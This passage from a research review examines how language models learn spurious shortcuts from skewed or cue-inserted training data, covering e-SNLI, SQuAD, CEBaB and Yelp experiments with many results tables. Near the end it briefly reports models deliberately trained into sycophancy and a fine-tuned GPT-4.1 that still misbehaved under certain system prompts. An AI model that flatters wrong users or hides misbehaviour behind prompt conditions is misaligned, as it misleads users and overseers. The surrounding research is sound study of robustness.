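To find out whether the content of the explanations matters, Ludan and colleagues shuffled them. Each training example received the explanation of another example with the same label, so that the text fitted the answer but had nothing to do with the input. They tried this in CREAK and e-SNLI with three generic cues. Average accuracy on the unskewed test sets was:

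| Dataset | No explanations | Shuffled explanations | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 68.1% | 72.6% | 79.7% |
| e-SNLI | 75.4% | 76.6% | 84.3% |

Shuffled explanations gave a little over a quarter of the benefit of correct ones. Ludan and colleagues speculate that even irrelevant text might distract the model from the cue. But the gain on e-SNLI is only 1.2 points, which is too small to need an explanation.

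In CREAK, shuffled explanations may have done worse than correct ones, even though their average correlation was lower (0.116 against 0.253). The lower average includes a correlation of −0.427 for the embedding cluster, which offsets the positive values for the other two cues. The clusters are numbered arbitrarily, so the minus sign may only mean that the numbers were swapped in that run. If we ignore the sign, the average for shuffled explanations rises to 0.401.

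A language model can also write the explanations. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human-written explanations and had it write the rest, given the correct labels. Compared with standard fine-tuning, GPT-3's explanations raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI. Human-written explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points.

Ludan and colleagues also tried to repair models after standard fine-tuning by putting ten unskewed e-SNLI examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.6% for the model trained with the plural-noun cue, and from 76.0% to 86.0% for the one trained with the present-tense cue. Those two models could evidently judge entailment but had relied on the cue instead. Accuracy barely changed for the model trained with the embedding-cluster cue, going from 70.6% to 71.2%. They didn't try this repair with the dataset-specific cues.

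Explanation training has had more mixed results on artefacts already present in released datasets. Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022) conclude in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that it can reduce robustness.

### What a few exceptions change

Ludan and colleagues varied the MCC only for the embedding cluster in e-SNLI, where a few exceptions to the cue made a large difference. The second column below is calculated from the MCC, assuming the exceptions are split evenly between the two labels.

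| MCC in the training set | Exceptions per 1,000 examples | Standard: accuracy | Standard: correlation | With explanations: accuracy | With explanations: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4% | 0.044 | 86.8% | 0.097 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8% | 0.211 | 82.8% | 0.147 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2% | 0.268 | 87.0% | 0.113 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0% | 0.367 | 86.8% | 0.130 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4% | 0.769 | 79.8% | 0.239 |

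Under standard fine-tuning, going from 400 exceptions to 50 cost 10.4 points of accuracy. Removing the last 50 cost another 19.6.

With 50 exceptions (5% of the training set), 25 entailed pairs lie outside the cluster and 25 non-entailed pairs lie inside it. These examples recovered about two-thirds of the drop from the 91.6% that GPT-3 reached after unskewed training.

The exact fraction is uncertain because the main results give 70.6% instead of 61.4% for the same cue at an MCC of 1, and a correlation of 0.595 instead of 0.769. On those figures, the 50 exceptions recovered about half the loss. On either set of figures, the last 50 exceptions made at least as much difference as the 350 before them.

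A cue that misleads a model at an MCC of 1 may mislead it much less at 0.9. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for usernames. GPT-3 relied more heavily on the username cue than on the cluster cue, so more exceptions might be needed to stop it from using usernames.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) also found limited and uneven damage from inserted cues when the correlation was imperfect. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, they trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in every correct answer. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but for some combinations of task and training method it held steady or improved slightly. They didn't test 100%, so it's unknown from their results whether the last few exceptions to the pattern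 matter as much for Llama as they did for GPT-3.

### More training data

When Ludan and colleagues repeated the e-SNLI experiment with 4,000 training examples, accuracy under standard fine-tuning rose at every MCC from 0.2 to 0.9. At 0.9, for instance, it rose from 81.0% to 83.2%, but at an MCC of 1 it fell from 61.4% to 58.8%.

The effect was larger for two cues that GPT-3 had largely resisted. With present tense as the cue in ComVE, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 81.6%, and the correlation rose from 0.074 to 0.316. With the same cue in SBIC, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 65.4%. Explanation-based fine-tuning with 4,000 examples gave much higher accuracy, at 94.8% in ComVE and 77.0% in SBIC.

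The cheaper training schedule went through the 4,000 examples once, whereas the original went through the 1,000 examples four times. GPT-3 therefore processed 4,000 examples in both cases, and the larger set only added variety. The researchers also raised the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model.

These results make the small drops for the perplexity cue in CREAK and the swapped-noun cue in ComVE less reassuring, because GPT-3 might have learned both cues from a larger training set. Ludan and colleagues did not repeat any of the dataset-specific experiments with 4,000 examples.

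### Smaller models

The last two columns are averages over the four generic cues. The contrast is clearest in ComVE under standard fine-tuning. Smaller models were tested on the generic cues but not on the dataset-specific ones.

| GPT-3 version | Parameters | Accuracy after unskewed training | Accuracy drop | Prediction-feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 79.2% | −29.9 | 0.884 |
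| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 87.4% | −35.4 | 0.816 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 92.2% | −28.7 | 0.633 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 97.0% | −5.1 | 0.140 |

Models can rely on shortcuts in ComVE too. Although Curie can do the task nearly as well as Davinci, it lost almost 29 points when a cue was available. Model size made less difference in the other datasets. In e-SNLI, for example, the average drop was 29.0 points for Ada and 20.3 for Davinci.

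This trend may not hold for other kinds of model and task. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters on factual recall, and found that stronger spurious correlations substantially hurt performance, even in the larger models. All of those models are smaller than Ada, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Ludan and colleagues also say that larger models benefit more from explanations, but in their tables for the generic cues, the average gain rose with model size only up to Curie. Explanations added 1.8 points of accuracy for Ada (the smallest model), 5.1 for Babbage, 8.4 for Curie and 6.3 for Davinci (the largest).

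Ada's results also show that a small accuracy drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. After explanation training, the cues lowered Ada's accuracy in ComVE by an average of only 1.3 points, yet its predictions still had a correlation of 0.827 with the cues. The drop was small because explanation training had already reduced Ada's accuracy without any cue to 52.4%, which left little room for it to fall further.

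### How far to trust the numbers

A test set of 500 gives fairly rough estimates. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* examples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 42.6% this is 2.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 4.3 points either way. For the difference between two accuracies, the two standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the following margins, if we treat the two scores as independent:

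| Dataset | Accuracy drop | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | −3.4 | ±2.6 |
| CREAK | −3.7 | ±4.7 |
| e-SNLI | −35.8 | ±5.0 |
| SBIC | −36.4 | ±5.6 |

The drops in e-SNLI and SBIC are far too large to be sampling error, but the drop in CREAK might be. The margin of error for a correlation near zero is about ±0.09, so the correlation of 0.055 in ComVE could also be chance. The correlation of 0.112 in CREAK is slightly outside that margin and may reflect a slight reliance on perplexity.

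These margins only cover the choice of test examples. Using different training examples, or repeating a run on the same ones, can also change the result, and Ludan and colleagues give no error bars. Their tables suggest that this variation is large. They report both 70.6% and 61.4% for the embedding cluster, and present tense in e-SNLI has 76.0% in one table and 85.8% in another. Differences of less than about 10 points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, but the difference between the two cues that GPT-3 learned and the two it ignored is much larger.

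All four tasks have only two possible answers, and the models are old. There appears to be no published replication of the dataset-specific experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers can no longer repeat them exactly because OpenAI shut down Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs there from January 6, 2027. Researchers could still run the experiments on models with downloadable weights. Cost should not be an obstacle, since each of the original fine-tuning experiments cost about $10.

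*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) use the same kind of filter on restaurant reviews, with mentions of ambiance as the cue. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) puts explanations into the prompt instead of the training data. With eight worked examples, explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6% on one adversarial NLI test set but lowered it from 88.1% to 86.4% on another. These results don't show whether a current model, fine-tuned on SBIC posts with a perfect username cue, would still call a friendly message offensive.

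## The same filtering in question answering and review datasets

Researchers have used the same kind of filter with other natural features, such as an answer's position in a passage and the topics a review mentions.

### Answers that are always in the first sentence

The SQuAD dataset consists of questions about short passages, and every answer is a run of words copied from the passage. Models for this task, called extractive question answering, usually predict the positions of the answer's first and last words. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) suspected that such models might learn where answers tend to be instead of how to find them.

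They kept the 28,263 training questions (out of 87,599) whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, and trained three models on them: BERT, XLNet and the older BiDAF. They tested the models on SQuAD's own development set, which is unskewed. The scores below are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. The last column shows scores for models trained on a random sample of 28,263 questions.

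| Model | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions | All questions, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 | 70.52 |
| BERT | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 | 85.06 |
| XLNet | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 | 88.32 |

(The XLNet row doesn't quite add up. A third of the test questions have their answer in the first sentence, so the two partial scores imply about 41 overall.)

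The position cue only narrows the search to the first sentence, where the model still has to find the right words, whereas the "@" in a username gave GPT-3 the whole answer. BERT evidently learned to find the right words in the first sentence, but it hardly ever did so anywhere else.

Questions about opening sentences may well differ from other questions, which could also lower the scores. Ko and colleagues checked this by shuffling the sentences of each training passage, which kept the same questions but spread the answers over the whole passage. BERT's F1 rose from 37.48 to 81.90. The choice of questions can therefore explain only about 3 of the 48 points that BERT lost relative to the random sample.

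Later sentences made weaker cues. BERT scored 43.14 when all the training answers were in the second sentence, 52.89 for the third, 58.01 for the fourth and 66.69 for the fifth or later, even though most of these training sets were smaller. Ko and colleagues attribute this to blurred sentence boundaries. The first sentence always starts at the first word, but the starting position of the fourth varies widely.

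Because they knew the cue, they could also recover most of the lost performance. During training, they gave every word in the first sentence a bonus, so that learning the position rule would do little to improve the model's predictions, and they removed the bonus for testing. A fixed bonus, which multiplied the odds of those words by *e* (about 2.7), raised BERT's F1 only to 42.24. When the model learned the size of the bonus, the exponent averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700, and F1 reached 81.64.

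### Which cue a model prefers

In real data, several cues often work on the same question. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three cues for extractive questions:

- **Position:** the answer is in the first sentence.
- **Word matching:** the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
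- **Type matching:** the passage contains only one name of the kind the question asks for, such as a single person for a "who" question.

They also compared two cues in RACE and ReClor, where each question has four answer options. The top-word cue is the word most strongly associated with correct options, which is "and" in RACE and "a" in ReClor. The overlap cue points to the option with the largest share of words that also appear in the passage and question.

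Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that every cue solves, then tested them on questions that only one cue solves. On extractive questions, the models did best where only position worked. They also did better where only word matching or only type matching worked than where no cue did, so they had learned a mixture of cues. On multiple-choice questions, the models did better early in training where only overlap worked, but by the end they did better where only the top word worked. The researchers suggest that a model needs hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" signals a correct answer, while it may be able to compare texts from the start.

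*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) found that models learn questions with a shortcut earlier than questions without one. The RACE and ReClor results show that the shortcut a model learns first is not necessarily the one it ends up preferring.

To put a number on how easy each cue is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues estimated a minimum description length. They built training sets in which only one of the cues works. A model starts with no training and predicts the first 0.1% of the answers by guessing. It then trains on those and predicts the answers up to 0.2%, trains again from scratch on everything so far, predicts up to 0.4%, and so on. The description length adds up how surprised the model was by each correct answer:

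*L* = Σ −log₂ *p*(correct answer)

A lower *L* means that the model needed fewer examples to start predicting well. The results, in thousands of bits, were:

| Dataset | Only cue that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
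| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Top word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Top word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question, or 6,000 bits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed only 520 bits when it could use the word "and" as a cue. In ReClor, with 300 questions, guessing takes 600 bits, so a model with only the overlap cue barely improved on guessing. The SQuAD results are less clear. For BERT, the difference between position and word matching is about as large as the variation between runs, and RoBERTa learned word matching more easily than position.

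Description length depends on the questions as well as the cue. Questions whose answers are in the first sentence may be easy for other reasons, and Shinoda and colleagues give no figure for a set in which none of the cues works. As further evidence, they plotted the training error around models that rely on a single cue, and it tended to stay low over a wider region for the preferred cues.

Finally, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training questions on which a cue fails. BERT scored equally well on questions with and without a working cue when this share was 70% for position, 80% for the top word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, questions where the cue worked stayed easier at almost every share. They conclude that the easier a cue is to learn, the fewer exceptions it takes to neutralize it. But they also cite work on grammatical tasks by Lovering and colleagues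 (2021) which suggests that easily extracted cues need *more* exceptions.

Equal scores seem a doubtful target anyway, because a question that shares many words with the answer sentence may be easier even for a model that does not use the overlap as a shortcut. The shares of exceptions are also much higher than the 5% that made a large difference to GPT-3 in e-SNLI, but that experiment measured recovered accuracy, which is a less demanding standard than equal scores.

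The 70% for position is consistent with SQuAD as released, where about 68% of the training answers are outside the first sentence. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT on the full dataset, it scored 88.68 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest. BERT therefore shows no sign of a position shortcut after training on the original SQuAD, though it can learn a severe one from a skewed selection of it.

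### Topics as cues

A review can mention food without using the word "food", for instance by complaining about a Thai steak. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested whether models learn shortcuts based on such topics, which they call concepts. (This is a different Zhou from the first author of *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*.)

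Filtering by topic requires knowing which topics each text mentions, and few datasets include that information. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT list the topics in each text, then chose frequent ones that shouldn't affect the label. ChatGPT then marked which of the chosen topics each text mentions in two rounds, and the researchers kept only the results on which both rounds agreed. CEBaB already had topic labels from people, and ChatGPT matched 90.4% of those for "service", close to the average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators.

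| Dataset | Texts and labels | Training examples | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Shoe | Shoe reviews, rated 0–4 | 70,117 | Size, color, style |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 14,956 | Acting, comedy, music |
| Yelp | Business reviews, positive or negative | 34,184 | Food, price, service |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews, rated 0–4 | 7,350 | Food, service, ambiance |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2,393 | Country, history |

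For each topic, they made a skewed training set by dropping the texts that mention the topic and have the less common label, such as negative restaurant reviews that mention food. They appear to have kept all the texts that don't mention it. This filter empties one cell of the two-by-two table instead of two. If the other three cells are equally large, the MCC is only 0.5, because a review that doesn't mention food can still be either positive or negative.

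Their measure of bias compares accuracy with and without the topic, separately for each label. For a dataset with two labels,

Bias = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

where *P* is the accuracy on positive texts, *N* is the accuracy on negative texts, and the subscript is 1 if the texts mention the topic and 0 if they don't. Suppose a mention of food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 80%. The bias is 5 − (−10) = 15. A model that follows the topic and nothing else would score 200. With five ratings, Zhou and colleagues average the same kind of difference over all pairs of ratings.

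They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The bias in CEBaB was:

| Topic | DistilBERT, original data | DistilBERT, skewed data | Llama 2, original data | Llama 2, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Service | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| Ambiance | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

Llama 2 was much less biased by the topics than DistilBERT, but its accuracy still fell from 75.57% to 65.09% on reviews that mention food and from 74.01% to 61.96% on the other reviews. Because its bias changed so little, the more likely cause of the drop is the filter itself, which removed every negative review that mentions food. A random sample of the same size, like the one Ko and colleagues used, would have helped separate these effects.

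Models had a sizable bias for some topics even without filtering. DistilBERT, trained on the original data, scored 12.07 for music in IMDB and 11.56 for style in Amazon Shoe. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that models pick up topic shortcuts from ordinary benchmarks. However, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 11.58 for style when its prompt contained only eight example reviews, balanced so that style didn't predict the rating, so it can't have learned the bias from those examples. It may already have had the association, as Zhou and colleagues suspect, or positive reviews that mention style may just be easier to recognize, and the bias measure can't separate these two explanations.

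In-context learning, where the model gets examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, generally produced weaker effects. Zhou and colleagues compared balanced prompts with skewed ones, in which all four examples with the topic had one label and all four without it had the other. Average accuracy on texts with the topic fell from 76.80% to 76.42%. For ambiance in CEBaB, the bias even fell slightly, from 2.58 to 2.21. Eight examples may be too few to establish a strong shortcut.

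To counter topic bias, Zhou and colleagues proposed adding the texts that a dataset lacks. If few negative reviews mention food, they have ChatGPT add food to negative reviews on other subjects. For example, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices to a negative review of a zoo. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with dropping texts until the labels balanced, and with masking the ten words most associated with each topic. The table gives the average size of the bias over the topics they tried to correct, eight for DistilBERT and ten for Llama 2.

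| Training data | DistilBERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Texts dropped | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Texts added | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Words masked | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that a topic shortcut relies on more than a few words, since masking doesn't eliminate it. The DistilBERT results support this, but for Llama 2, masking ten words worked about as well as writing new reviews.

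### The CEBaB ambiance test bed

Two later papers use a stricter filter on CEBaB. They keep reviews that mention ambiance and have a high rating (3 or 4), and reviews that don't mention it and have a low rating (0 to 2). The excluded combinations form an anti-test set. Both papers use this setup to test how a training method affects a shortcut.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning an undesirable behavior by asking for that behavior during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the skewed reviews with an added instruction to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance, then left the instruction out at test time. They hoped the model would learn to favor ambiance only when instructed to.

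The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data, averaged over at least ten training runs. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough. Telling the model only at test time to ignore categories also made little difference. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions tended to work better the more strongly they produced the unwanted ratings before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.90 here, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 in three other experiments on unwanted behavior.

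Each prompt in this experiment also listed the concepts that the review mentions, to make the correlation easier to learn. The cue therefore did not come from filtering alone, since the model could look for "ambiance" in that list. But inoculation prompting also clearly beat the alternatives in another version, with food as the cue and no list.

A model that passes the test with a neutral prompt may still use the shortcut under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, still misbehaved under certain system prompts, including a benign one. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent check on CEBaB.

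In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute studied methods that train a model to be self-consistent. In one method, the model writes three answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have a bad habit, then measured whether consistency training strengthened or weakened it. They instilled the ambiance habit with 2,019 of their 4,038 skewed reviews and tested for it with 4,279 counterexamples.

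Five consistency training methods, which train a model on its own answers, had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut, which weakened in 50% of 173 runs. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, weakened in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training is roughly neutral for this spurious correlation but not in general.

The design may partly explain the neutral result. The prompts for the second round of training presumably came from the 2,019 remaining reviews, which have the same skew. On those reviews, applying the ambiance rule leads to the same verdict as reading carefully, so the model's own answers contain few exceptions that could weaken the rule.

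Two other methods train the model to respond alike to a plain prompt and a version with a misleading addition. The method that compares the model's internal activations increased reliance on ambiance by an average of 9.5 points, while the method that compares its outputs reduced it by 13.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant over 20 runs. Across all the bad habits, models trained with the output method averaged only 25.7% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25%. They may therefore have relied less on ambiance because they had lost most of their abilities.

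### When the cue may be a good reason

Ambiance is less clearly spurious than an "@", because a pleasant dining room is a good reason to rate a restaurant highly. The cue, however, is any *mention* of ambiance, including complaints about noise or dirty tables. The filter drops every low-rated review that mentions ambiance, so most of the mentions left in the training set are presumably praise. A model trained on them can't easily learn to distinguish mentioning ambiance from praising it.

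This makes errors harder to interpret. Suppose a diner loved the room, hated the food and gave the restaurant a 1, but the model predicts a 3. The model may have put too much weight on the diner's opinion of the room, which is a legitimate reason for a rating, and a human reader could make the same mistake. If the diner also complained about the room, that explanation no longer applies, and a topic shortcut becomes much more plausible. The same is true if the model predicts a 1 for a review that raves about the food because the review never mentions the room. All three errors lower accuracy on the anti-test set equally.

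An ideal model would ignore usernames entirely, but ambiance is part of what people like about restaurants, so relying on it less isn't always an improvement. A cleaner test would add a sentence to a review that mentions the dining room without giving a reason to like it, such as "The dining room has twelve tables," and check whether the predicted rating goes up.

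## Cues written into the text: tokens, phrases, names and styles

Experimenters who insert a cue aren't limited to the combinations of cue and label that a dataset happens to contain. If they add the word "honestly" to randomly chosen five-star reviews, those reviews won't otherwise differ systematically from other five-star reviews. The drawback is that nobody wrote the resulting text. How much this matters depends on the cue, which can be anything from a meaningless token to an actor's name.

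### Tokens

*A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* follows He and colleagues in putting a label token before each NLI hypothesis. If the three labels are equally common, the strength setting *p* equals the MCC between having the entailment token and being an entailment pair, which makes it easy to compare with the filtering experiments.

An ordinary classifier gradually lost accuracy as *p* rose. The test pairs had no cue tokens, and a hypothesis-only model gets all of them wrong. A generative classifier, which picks the label that makes the premise most probable given the hypothesis, did about equally well at every *p*. Given only the hypothesis, it assigns every label the same probability, so a token in the hypothesis can't favor a label by itself.

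Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, trained BERT to tell short sentences from long ones. They put token A before about 90% of the short sentences and token B before about 90% of the long ones, and gave the rest the opposite token. BERT classified every training sentence correctly, including the exceptions. To check whether it still relied on the tokens, they estimated how much each training sentence influenced a given prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a typical long sentence with token B, other long sentences with B had 0.15 more influence on average than long sentences with A. BERT was evidently sensitive to the token, but this doesn't show that any prediction depended on it. Swapping the token in new sentences would have tested that directly.

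To test salience methods, Bastings and colleagues needed a cue that the model was sure to use. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted tokens into the copies, and labeled the copies according to those tokens, regardless of content. A rave review with the token for "negative" was therefore labeled negative. Unlike in the username experiment, judging the content doesn't work on these copies, so the results don't show which rule a model would use if both worked.

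They also made two cues from pairs of tokens. In one, a token determines the label only if a second token is present, and in the other, the order of the two tokens determines the label. Both imitate phrases such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews, where no single word indicates the rating.

The table shows the share of inserted tokens in short film reviews that each salience method ranked at the top. The LSTM is an older kind of model than BERT.

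| Salience method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient size | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient size measures how strongly the model's output reacts to a small change in a word's embedding. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding. LIME masks random sets of words and estimates each word's contribution from how the predictions change.

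For the LSTM, gradient size identified a single-token cue almost every time, but only about half of the tokens in a two-token cue. Testing it only on the simplest cue would have overstated how well it works. These figures come from single runs, but many of the differences are large.

### Seven kinds of cue

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, which called such tokens unrealistic, offers seven alternatives. (In this section, "Zhou and colleagues" means this paper, not the study of topics in reviews.) Zhou and colleagues inserted the first five into Yelp reviews rated one to five stars and short texts labeled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. They used the last two in beer reviews, where the model predicts the rating for palate, meaning how the beer feels in the mouth.

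| Kind of cue | Goes with high ratings | Goes with low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | "Honestly" before a random sentence | No "honestly" |
| Synonym | One of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | None of these phrases |
| Category | Opening sentence that names a country as the place of writing | The same sentence with a city |
| Register | Formal wording | Casual wording |
| Author | Shakespeare's style | Hemingway's style |
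| Concept occurrence | Added passage about aroma | Added passage about appearance |
| Concept correlation | Added praise of the aroma | Added criticism of the aroma |

The cue is the word "honestly". Every existing instance was first deleted from the texts. The word was then inserted into Yelp reviews with a probability that rises with the star rating: 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five. For the emotion texts, the probability rises from 0% for neutral to 100% for excitement. A strength parameter λ multiplies these probabilities in the training set, so at λ = 0.8 only 80% of five-star reviews contain "honestly". The skewed test set matches the training set at λ = 1. The anti-test set reverses the pattern, so every one-star review has the word and no five-star review does.

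This cue is weaker than the username cue because it doesn't determine the rating. At λ = 1, the best guess is five stars for a review with "honestly" and one star for a review without it. Each guess is right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On the anti-test set, the same rule is always wrong.

BERT's accuracy with "honestly" was 63.4% on the skewed test set and 36.4% on the anti-test set. Since it did better than the rule on both, it must have used the content of the reviews as well. With author style as the cue, it scored 60.4% and 33.3%, a drop about as large, although style was supposed to be the subtler cue. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhou and colleagues used only 4,500 training reviews for the style cues, since rewriting texts is slow, and 9,500 for the others.

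The next table gives the accuracy gap between the two test sets at λ = 1, in percentage points. A2R, CR and AFR are training methods meant to make models robust. A2R and CR select the parts of a text that justify the label and base the prediction on them. AFR trains BERT until it overfits, then retrains its last layer with more weight on underrepresented kinds of examples.

| Dataset | Cue | BERT | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
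|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Single term | 27.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 27.2 |
| Yelp | Synonym | 18.7 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 20.4 |
| Yelp | Category | 26.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Yelp | Register | 19.3 | 8.6 | 29.8 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Yelp | Author | 27.1 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| Emotions | Single term | 71.2 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 69.5 |
| Emotions | Synonym | 40.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 64.9 |
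| Emotions | Category | 57.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 42.1 |
| Emotions | Register | 58.8 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 10.4 | 60.0 |
| Emotions | Author | 55.0 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 54.0 |
| Beer | Concept occurrence | 12.4 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Beer | Concept correlation | 21.7 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 22.6 |

Llama 3 was much more robust than BERT on Yelp, and the category cue barely affected it. But it did worse than BERT with author style in the emotion texts and with concept correlation in the beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be better at detecting subtle features and so more likely to use them as shortcuts. Their claim that simple inserted words are unlikely to affect sophisticated models fits their results less well, since inserting "honestly" lowered Llama 3's score by 34.6 points in the emotion texts.

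Larger models weren't consistently more robust either. With author style in Yelp, the gap was 5.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 10.6 for the 13-billion-parameter version. With "honestly" in the emotion texts, the gap was 48.9 points for the smaller model and 20.7 for the larger. The larger model had a gap of 55.7 points with "honestly" in Yelp, but this looks like a single failed run, because the variance column contains a division error and the model scored below chance even on unmodified reviews.

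None of the robust methods worked for every cue. A2R almost eliminated the category gap, perhaps because it selects whole sentences and the cue has its own sentence. Selecting sentences can't remove a writing style, and with the style cues in Yelp, A2R did worse than BERT. Its small gaps also come with low accuracy. With the category cue in Yelp, A2R scored 50.1% on the anti-test set, whereas Llama 3 scored 69.2%.

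Weaker cues did much less damage, as they had with GPT-3. For BERT on Yelp, the gap with "honestly" fell from 27.0 points at λ = 1 to 8.5 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 0.6. The absence of "honestly" rules out five stars only at λ = 1. The author cue's effect shrank more slowly, with gaps of 27.1, 11.6 and 7.2 points. In the emotion texts, where the training sets were the same size for both cues, the gap at λ = 0.6 was 18.6 points for author style and 5.5 for "honestly". Style was therefore more harmful than "honestly" at strengths closer to those of natural cues. A style affects many words at once, which may make it easier to learn from imperfect data.

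### Subtle isn't the same as realistic

Beer reviewers don't write in Shakespeare's style, although a review in that style is a more elaborate cue than a made-up token. The cue may not be subtle either, since a model could detect it from a few words like "Hark", "dost" and "thine", which appear in the example that Zhou and colleagues give.

Formal and casual wording both occur in ordinary reviews. Zhou and colleagues justify this cue by pointing out that professional critics write more formally than the public and often give lower ratings. In their data, however, formal wording goes with high ratings. The experiment still tests whether a model can learn the cue, but the correlation is the reverse of the one they argue might arise naturally.

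The style cues also depend on Llama 2 70B, which rewrote the texts. Both styles in each pair come from the same model, so the label is predicted by differences between the two sets of rewrites, not by general signs of machine writing. If the Hemingway-style versions are shorter or leave out more detail, these differences become unintended cues, much as filtering for usernames can bring in other features. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on output length could cut off long texts, that the model could add irrelevant material to short ones, and that rewriting could shift the rating of a middling review. They checked samples by hand and had GPT-4 rate the rewrites for faithfulness. Most average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 5, but a 4 on their scale means that the meaning or attitude is only 75% similar.

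Rewriting neutral or joyful remarks in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway probably blurred the emotion the model was supposed to recognize. BERT scored about 91% on the skewed emotion test sets when the cue was "honestly", synonyms or place names, but only 73.7% when it was author style. Llama 3 scored 84.0% on the original texts but 74.8% on the rewritten ones, even though the style helped it there. When the emotion is harder to recognize from the content, a model is more likely to rely on the style.

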